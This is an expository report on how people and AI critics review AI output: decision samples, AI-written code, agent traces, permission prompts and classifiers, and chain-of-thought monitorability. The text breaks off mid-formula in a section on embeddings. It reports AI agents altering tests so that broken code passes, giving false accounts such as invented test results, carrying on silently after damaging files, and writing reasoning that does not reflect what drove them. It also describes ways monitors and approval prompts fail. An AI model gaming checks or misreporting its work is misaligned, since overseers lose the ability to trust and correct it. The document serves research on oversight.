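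Reviewing some cases at random reveals the change. Suppose the reviewer takes the top 80 cases, which contain 26 errors, and a random 20 of the other 920, which contain 24. The reviewer then catches about 16 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 18. Over ten batches of 1,000, the reviewer would catch about three errors among the 200 random cases before the new layout spread, and about nine afterwards. Because the reviewer misses 40 per cent of errors, three catches in 200 cases suggest an error rate of about 2.5 per cent, not 1.5. Someone should also check that the overrides were right, since a reviewer who wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct judgments would add about ten false overrides to the three real catches.

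The random cases should be mixed in with the ranked ones and left unmarked. If reviewers know that a case was chosen at random, they will expect the AI's decision to be correct and may look less carefully.

A simulation of American food assistance, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), gives an idea of how much review outside the flags can matter. It estimates how many jurisdictions would reach a target for payment errors if staff reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged, or combined this with ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases:

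| AI's detection of the errors it is able to detect | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 17 | 25 |
| Perfect | 21 | 27 |

Combined review with the weaker AI did better than reviewing only flagged cases with a perfect one, because the AI cannot detect some types of error, however well it detects the rest. The numbers depend on assumptions, including that 80 per cent of flags are real errors. Ordinary review also costs more, so the table doesn't show how large its share should be. It suggests that an organisation should not set that share to zero just because the AI has become very good at finding familiar errors.

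### When a second reviewer helps

After the reviewer has checked the top 100 cases, 12 errors remain among the 78 or so that they confirmed. That is an error rate of 15 per cent, much higher than in the unreviewed cases, so these look like a good place for a second reviewer. How many of the 12 the second reviewer catches depends on how similar the two people are. If both have a catch rate of H, and ρ is the correlation between which errors they catch, then

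second reviewer's catch rate on errors the first missed = H × (1 − ρ).

With H = 0.6, the second reviewer would catch about seven of the 12 if there were no correlation, three or four if the correlation were 0.5, and none if it were 1.

Rare errors make reviewers more alike, since everyone becomes reluctant to object at the same time. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10 per cent of the cell images were cancerous and individuals missed 51.1 per cent of those. Taking the majority answer of up to seven people increased the share of misses. The arithmetic is simple: if each of three people independently finds a target with probability H, the majority finds it with probability

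H³ + 3H²(1 − H).

Suppose three reviewers make unrelated mistakes and are equally likely to catch an AI error. If each catches less than half of the errors, a majority vote catches fewer than one reviewer would alone. When each catches 40 per cent, for example, the majority catches only 35 per cent. Letting any one of the three override the AI would catch 78 per cent, but would raise a false-override rate of 5 per cent per reviewer to 14 per cent overall.

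Review by two people can still compare well with other remedies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But a second reviewer with the same training, the same screen and the same expectation that nothing is wrong will tend to miss the same errors. Someone who works from the original documents, or looks for a different kind of mistake, has a better chance of finding what the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer should also decide before learning what the first one thought, because a colleague's approval can also anchor their judgment.

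## Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers have long checked each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, and many now also check changes written by AI coding agents. Unlike a risk score, code is text that the reviewer can read in full, but the reviewer still has to work out how the program will behave, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

### A wrong function that passes its test

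Suppose a gym needs to calculate what a member owes. The requirement is to add up the charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. An AI agent writes this function in Python:

```
def balance(entries):
    total = 0
    for kind, amount in entries:
        if kind == "charge":
            total += amount
    return total
```

The gym's test has charges of 30 and 20 and a cancelled charge of 15. The function correctly returns 50, so the test passes. But the function ignores refunds, so for a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, it returns 50 instead of 0.

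Every line in the function is sensible, but one line is missing, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the code with the requirement. The passing test makes that comparison seem unnecessary, although the test shows only that the function works for one list of entries. Testing every possible input is rarely feasible, since a function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion of them.

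### An experiment with silent defects

The function above is a simplified version of one used in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 36 people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed, and in the last two it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed the checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

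Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

They had rarely skipped checking altogether:

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
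| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a check aimed at a specific risk.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In the gym example, running another test with a cancelled charge would count as checking but could not reveal the refund problem.

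People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers find more defects. Skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom used them.

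The overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged two gym classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The code for that defect used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

After the first three tasks, participants saw how they had done. In the second round, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. More of their checks exposed the defect and they recognised it more often, although they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of this improvement.

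A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the task came just after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9 per cent) when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had six people, and two more successes would have raised its rate to 27 per cent. Across all tasks, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure, so the effect may not be real.

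### More code and fewer comments per line

At work, reviewers also face much more code than before. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared changes to open-source AI software from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those in the nine months to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

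| Changes submitted by | Share reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines in June 2026, relative to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People with no detected AI use | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% |
| People with detected AI use | Typically 8 points lower | 36% |
| Accounts that submit changes in bulk | Fell from about 50% to below 30% | Too few comments for a reliable trend |

The gap between the first two rows disappears when the researchers weight by contributor, so a few very active people may have caused it. The share for the bulk accounts was about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout.

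Reviewers may be doing as much as before despite the fall in comments. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code than in early 2024. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would drop to 35 per cent of their earlier level. Each line may still be getting less attention, but AI tools may also have taken over the small corrections that people used to write.

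The share of changes reviewed is just as hard to interpret, because an approval can follow an hour of study or a glance. Neither measure counts the bugs that reviewers caught or missed. Bodkin and colleagues use such figures only as hints about where to look more closely, and say that neither stable nor falling figures would prove whether understanding is good or bad.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, 55 per cent found large changes hard to review, and 51 per cent had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

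Using AI to review the code doesn't seem to be enough. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The remedies developers rated most helpful were organisational support for review and moving work back to authors, for example by having them check a change before a colleague sees it. Of those asked, 71 per cent said their own reviewing had moved towards questions of design and intent.

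### Giving the reviewer something to check against

A human reviewer is most likely to have side information about what the code is meant to do. The gym's manager knows that members get refunds, but an agent may not have that information unless someone provides it. Several practices make it easier to compare the code with what people want.

**Stated requirements.** *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five functions. When the bug broke an unwritten convention of the field, sometimes every review missed it. For example, one function used the wrong method for its purpose to estimate values between known points, and all five reviews declared it correct. A human reviewer who did not know the convention would have had no more reason to object.

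**Tests chosen by the reviewer.** Before reading the code, a reviewer can write down an input and the expected result for each part of the requirement. In the gym example, "subtract refunds" leads directly to the test that exposes the error. If the agent that misread the requirement also writes the tests, they may repeat its mistake. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 online posts and found developers complaining that agents had altered tests so that broken code would pass. The researchers had searched for the phrase "AI slop", so their sample can't be used to estimate how common this is. Still, a reviewer should check for changes to the tests before trusting the result.

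**Small changes.** Some developers in these discussions described limits of 500 lines per change. Splitting up a change lets the reviewer compare each part with one requirement, although the total amount of code stays the same. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers were worse at catching bugs in larger and more mixed changes.

**Types.** A type declares what kinds of value a program may use. If the programmer declares that each entry is a charge, a refund or a cancellation, some type checkers can reject code that does not handle all three. This would expose the missing refund line, but not a line that added refunds instead of subtracting them.

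**Proofs.** A programmer can also state formally that the balance must equal the charges minus the refunds. Software can then check a proof that the function meets this requirement for every possible input, so the reviewer has to judge one statement instead of the whole function. But if the statement is wrong, the function can pass this check and still compute the wrong balance.

Even an assertion, a short line of code stating what must be true of a result, can be hard for people to judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. One function in the paper checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. Its assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it rejects the correct answer for a list such as 2, 2.

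The programmers caught only 49 per cent of the wrong assertions and rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones (the false-override rate), which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. They were equally confident when judging correct and wrong assertions. Explanations in plain English did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did. Someone reviewing an assertion should therefore try it on concrete examples, just as they would with the code.

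### AI critics

Organisations disagree about whether people should still review code. Newman and colleagues cite the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review, while guidelines from the Debian software project require it for every change. The value of human review depends largely on how well AI critics, models that look for faults in code, can replace or help a human reviewer.

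In an early test at OpenAI, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written answers and describe them, so the researchers had known errors to measure against. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer.

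When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They improved the result mostly by deleting bad comments and less often by adding new ones. The programs were short, and inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, so the study provides little evidence about large software projects.

Current AI reviewers work on whole projects. Yang and colleagues tested them on code changes that had introduced real bugs, which people later found and fixed. In 1,000 open-source cases, the best reviewer identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its five most serious comments on each change. Five months earlier, the best figure had been 47.7 per cent.

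The AI named 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people discovered only after accepting it. Human reviewers and the AI could therefore each catch bugs that the other misses. Every change in the test contained a bug, so the results do not show how often the AI would object to correct code. The AI also did much worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

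#### When the critic names the defect and approves the code

A critic can also find a defect and still approve the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check showed that 55 were wrong. The models worked at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The d′ values are calculated here from the two rates:

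| Model | Effort | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | 1.1 |
| | High | 55% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | 1.2 |
| | High | 51% | 9% | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | 0.8 |
| | High | 49% | 11% | 1.2 |

More effort seems to have made the models better at telling wrong code from right, not just stricter, although 6 per cent of the correct changes is only two changes. Even the best setting accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes.

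Across all settings, including medium effort, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, the model's comments named the defect that made the change wrong. If someone had read these comments and acted on all 111, the catch rate would have risen from 41 to 64 per cent. The researchers did not analyse the comments on correct changes that the models accepted, so nobody knows how many comments about harmless issues this person would also have had to consider.

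Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. At high effort, Opus accepted only one of the six changes that clearly broke a requirement. AI models made these classifications, and no human validated them. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes an AI review tool.

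The study suggests that a person can help by deciding whether a defect matters. A function that ignores refunds is harmless in a gym that never gives any, and the manager knows whether the gym gives refunds. To use this knowledge, the reviewer has to see the critic's comments as well as its verdict.

A second AI critic may add less. Haiku at high effort caught about half of all the wrong changes, but only five of the 26 that Opus at medium effort missed.

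#### When to show the critic's comments

Showing reviewers the AI's comments too early can stop them from looking for other problems. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started with an automated review found hardly any of the planted problems that it had missed. The paper suggests showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. This takes more time, as it does with other kinds of decision, but it preserves whatever the reviewers would have found alone.

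AI suggestions can also add to reviewers' work. When Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes based on their comments, reviews took longer, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's fix as well as their colleague's code. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author.

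### Auditing whether authors understand their code

If reviewers cannot read everything, an organisation can instead check whether the people who submit AI-written code understand it. Baltes and colleagues quote a developer who did this informally by asking submitters what their code did and refusing to approve it when they did not know.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a formal version, called a comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. It would work as follows:

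1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it before telling the people responsible.
2. At short notice, those people attend a meeting of about 90 minutes. They explain the design, what the code does, how it can fail and why they made their decisions. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
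3. For every important aspect, at least one person must show that they understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if the field itself doesn't know.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team has corrected the problem. Teams can appeal.

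The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 25 per cent of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Passing 17 audits in a row is therefore good evidence that less than a quarter of the company's work would fail, but one piece in 20 could still be poorly understood.

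The audits could go wrong if teams study the code just before the meeting, if auditors who depend on the company for income are lenient, or if managers blame individuals. The proposed safeguards are short notice, outside supervision of the auditors and a ban on punishing participants. Competition could also push companies to weaken the rules. Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company.

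Even if the audits measured understanding well, they would not directly measure whether people catch errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved more silent defects than beginners but still missed 43 per cent. An author might explain every line of the gym's function correctly and never think of refunds. An auditor could find that gap by asking what happens when a member gets a refund.

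## Reviewing agent logs and approving actions

An AI agent that writes code also runs commands, opens files and visits websites, and the effects of these actions may never appear in the code. People can check the actions after the agent has finished by reading the trace, which is the record of its steps. The trace shows the whole run, but any damage may already be done. People can also approve or refuse each action before it happens. This lets them prevent damage, but they often see only a single command when they decide.

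### Judging a finished run from its trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies by Microsoft researchers. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace contains a plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

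In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and could step in at any time. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 produced a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 answers were wrong. In the most common mistake, which occurred in six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, the trace listed three items added to a restaurant order. The participant believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

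Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three shorter summaries on finished runs:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

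Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website and compared the right prices without showing that it misread one of them.

For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took people to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the redesign. The counts in the first two rows are worked out here from the reported averages:

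| | Original trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign seems to have helped people find errors faster, although the difference in time could be due to chance. It did not help them find more errors, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that the researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met appeared with a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

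### How traces affect AI overseers

A detailed trace might also make an AI overseer more trusting or more suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five models on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant. The recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke one of them, and the overseer always had a customer review that exposed the error. The researchers changed only the trace:

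| Trace | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Step for each criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| The same, plus a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

Longer traces mainly raised the overseers' criterion for approving work, so they rejected more good work. There is less evidence about their sensitivity (d′) because they caught almost every error, so the estimate depends on a handful of misses and could not have risen much.

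When half of the recommendations are wrong, adding the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. When a tenth are wrong, a missed error must be at least 135 times as bad.

Some of the false alarms occurred because the customer reviews in these tests did not show which restaurant they were about. Adding the name reduced false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models that the longest trace affected most. These models still raised more false alarms when the traces were more detailed, while two Claude models changed little.

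This is almost the opposite of what happened with people, who found a sensible-looking process reassuring. But no people judged the restaurant tasks, and the evidence against each wrong answer was plainly visible. These models might also miss an error buried in a long log.

### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve its commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that on most of its plans a classifier, an AI model that blocks dangerous actions, would take over this job. In support of the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier stopped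 89 per cent:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught nearly everything the testers caught. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands it let through, they would have stopped six, or about 5 per cent.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habit is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic does not say that it randomised when the commands appeared, and people who click through prompts quickly may make up more of the group that reached the later prompts.

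Anthropic was defending a product change. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and less reason than a real user to care what the agent did. The 13.6 per cent figure may therefore be too low for developers at work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands, so their d′ is unknown.

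Data from real use also favour the classifier, but they are weaker evidence. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious about the classifier. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where an agent went further than its user wanted, and blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. The post warns against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

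Many developers seem to approve some of an agent's actions without close review, even if they review its code carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, which was not significantly different. The share who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

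### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This doesn't necessarily mean that people review plans better, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, whereas rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. People might still judge plans more carefully, for several reasons.

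A plan describes the work in ordinary language, while a prompt often shows a command whose effects the user has to work out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language prompts on people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the excessive actions and 6 per cent of the required ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the wording may not be the reason. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to files were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, which also suggests that having something concrete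 to check helps.

People seem to consider an action's possible consequences when deciding whether to approve it. In Yan's study, 88 per cent of those who reviewed every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 per cent allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 77 per cent of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But working on high-stakes systems does not guarantee careful review. Developers of safety-critical systems told Wu and colleagues that they approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Stakes also do not easily explain why people reject plans more often than single commands, since a single command can delete a disk.

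**Frequency.** A user may see one plan and then dozens of prompts, which could tire them. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers fits this explanation, and a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time. Yet in Yan's study, people who saw only 10 prompts because a model handled the other actions blocked 54 per cent of the unwanted actions, no better than those who saw all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The rarity of errors could also matter more than the number of prompts, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session.

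Users know their own intentions better than anyone, so they can check whether a plan matches them. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) than because it was about to run a risky command (34 per cent). The classifier lacks this information about intentions. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions the classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. The user could say at once whether they had, but Anthropic's paid testers had few intentions of their own to compare a command with.

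No study has separated these reasons. Researchers could do so by testing users on their own projects, showing the same unwanted step to some in a plan and to others in an approval prompt, and varying the wording and the number of prompts.

Even a carefully reviewed plan does not show what the agent actually did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, most of them from one company. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of the agent's work and skimmed the log or skipped it. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which made relying on the plan less risky.

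### What a log can omit or misstate

A log can record every command correctly but leave out what the commands did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the command can also read the user's private login key and change their settings. The permission prompt and the log may not show either action.

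Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among cases where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11 per cent. These percentages cover only cases that someone discovered and reported.

A trace also tends to leave out what the agent did not do. In the Microsoft studies, the agent often compiled a list of recipes without scrolling to the section that contained more. A reviewer could check every recipe on the list and never learn that others were missing. Participants asked for information about sources the agent had not consulted and facts it had looked for but not found.

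### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the model

Many traces include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering or acting. It looks like a direct view of the reasons for an action. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be misleading, with a test for each:

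| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model had already settled on its answer and the text justifies it afterwards | Add something that changes the answer, such as a hint, and see whether the text mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer gets worse |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the answer gets worse |

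*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a test of the second kind to 16 leading models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. For most of the models, the answer often didn't depend on the steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on school mathematics, where 54 per cent of the steps were necessary. An unnecessary step may still be true, and a model may not need written reasoning to tell whether a film review is positive, one of the tasks tested. But the result shows that a reviewer can't assume the steps on the screen produced the answer.

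People who use agents have noticed errors in these explanations too. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues in 2025 that his agent's explanations of its own reasons were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, and always sounded confident.

Models' reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman collected what developers disclosed about their models in 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, but still found its reasoning readable and informative. Anthropic continued to find unfaithful reasoning in its tests, although less of it in more powerful models. The companies used different tests, so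 these results do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

Written reasoning is still worth checking, because it sometimes reveals a problem that the actions do not. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that an action is safe. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they cannot lead it to approve an action. Including the agent's messages and the output of its tools made the classifier worse at catching unwanted actions.

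### Rewriting a log line

Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user had asked it to replace a word in a file, and Codex asked for permission to run a script of several commands. This is the command that changes the file:

```
sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo
```

The same action could appear like this:

```
Requested:   replace "hello" with "replaced" in ../foo
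Effect:      changes 1 word in 1 file
Scope:       /home/user/foo, outside the project folder
Reversible:  not automatically; no copy of the old file
```

The reviewer can now compare the request with the effect without knowing what `sed` does. The third line shows that the file is outside the project, which only people who know the two-dot notation could see in the original. From the last line, the reviewer knows to make a copy first if the file matters. Swapping the words back later would not be safe, because it would also change any "replaced" that was already there.

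The prompt should also make clear how much the user is agreeing to. Codex offered an option to stop asking about `sed -i`. A user who only wanted to approve this one change might choose that option and thereby permit similar edits to other files.

If the agent writes the new description itself, it can be as wrong as the list of items in the restaurant order, so the description should come from software that observes the effects. Zhong and colleagues built such a system, called YoloFS. It lets the agent's commands run but keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the user can review what actually changed and reject it. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents that could see a list of their changes detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The tests did not measure whether people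 catch more errors when they review changes to files instead of commands.

Some actions, such as reading a password or sending an email, need review beforehand because they cannot be undone. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and interrupted the user less. This leaves the user more time for each remaining decision, though Yan's results suggest that people will not necessarily use that time to check more carefully.

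## Reviewing embeddings and other internal numbers of a model

Software can rewrite a log line so that people understand it, but some of what a model produces is only numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents an input such as a sentence, a photograph or the gene activity of a cell. Similar inputs get similar lists, so software can find related cases by measuring the distances between lists. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes while turning its input into output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

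Even an expert can't tell a good embedding from a bad one by looking at it, because the individual numbers usually have no fixed meaning. Suppose two cases have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Rotating all embeddings by a quarter turn changes these to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). The distance between the two cases is still 1.41, so software that compares distances gives the same results. The relationships between embeddings matter, and nobody can see those across thousands of dimensions.

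The reviewer therefore judges a readout, which is text, a picture or a score made from the numbers.

### The limit set by the readout

A reviewer can learn no more about the numbers from a readout than the readout carries. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. Let Z be the numbers, R a readout made from them, and J a judgment that the reviewer bases on R alone. Then

I(Z; J) ≤ I(Z; R),

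where I is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model's activations show which of eight equally likely languages a user speaks, which is three bits of information. A readout that shows only whether the language is one of the four European ones carries one bit. Four languages remain possible, however long the reviewer studies it.

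A readout can still help people by making information easier to use, as the two bars did for the leaking water tank. Reviewers may also have other information, such as the original photograph, and the inequality does not limit what they learn from it.

### What a flat map loses

The most common readout of embeddings is a map on which each case is a dot. Take three cases with the embeddings A = (0, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 5) and C = (1, 0, 0), and draw them by their first two coordinates:

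| Pair | True distance | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 5.1 | 1 |

A and B fall on the same spot, although B and C are the only pair farther apart. A reviewer looking for the case most like A would choose B, even though B is five times as far from A as C is.

Drawing the first and third coordinates instead would preserve all three distances. With more cases and dimensions, it may be impossible to preserve every distance in a flat drawing. For example, no flat drawing can show four points all equally far from each other, like the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges, without changing some of the distances relative to others.

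Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point near its closest neighbours and give up on most other distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how t-SNE works. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight as a neighbour:

weight = exp(−d²/2σ²) / (sum of the same expression over all points other than i),

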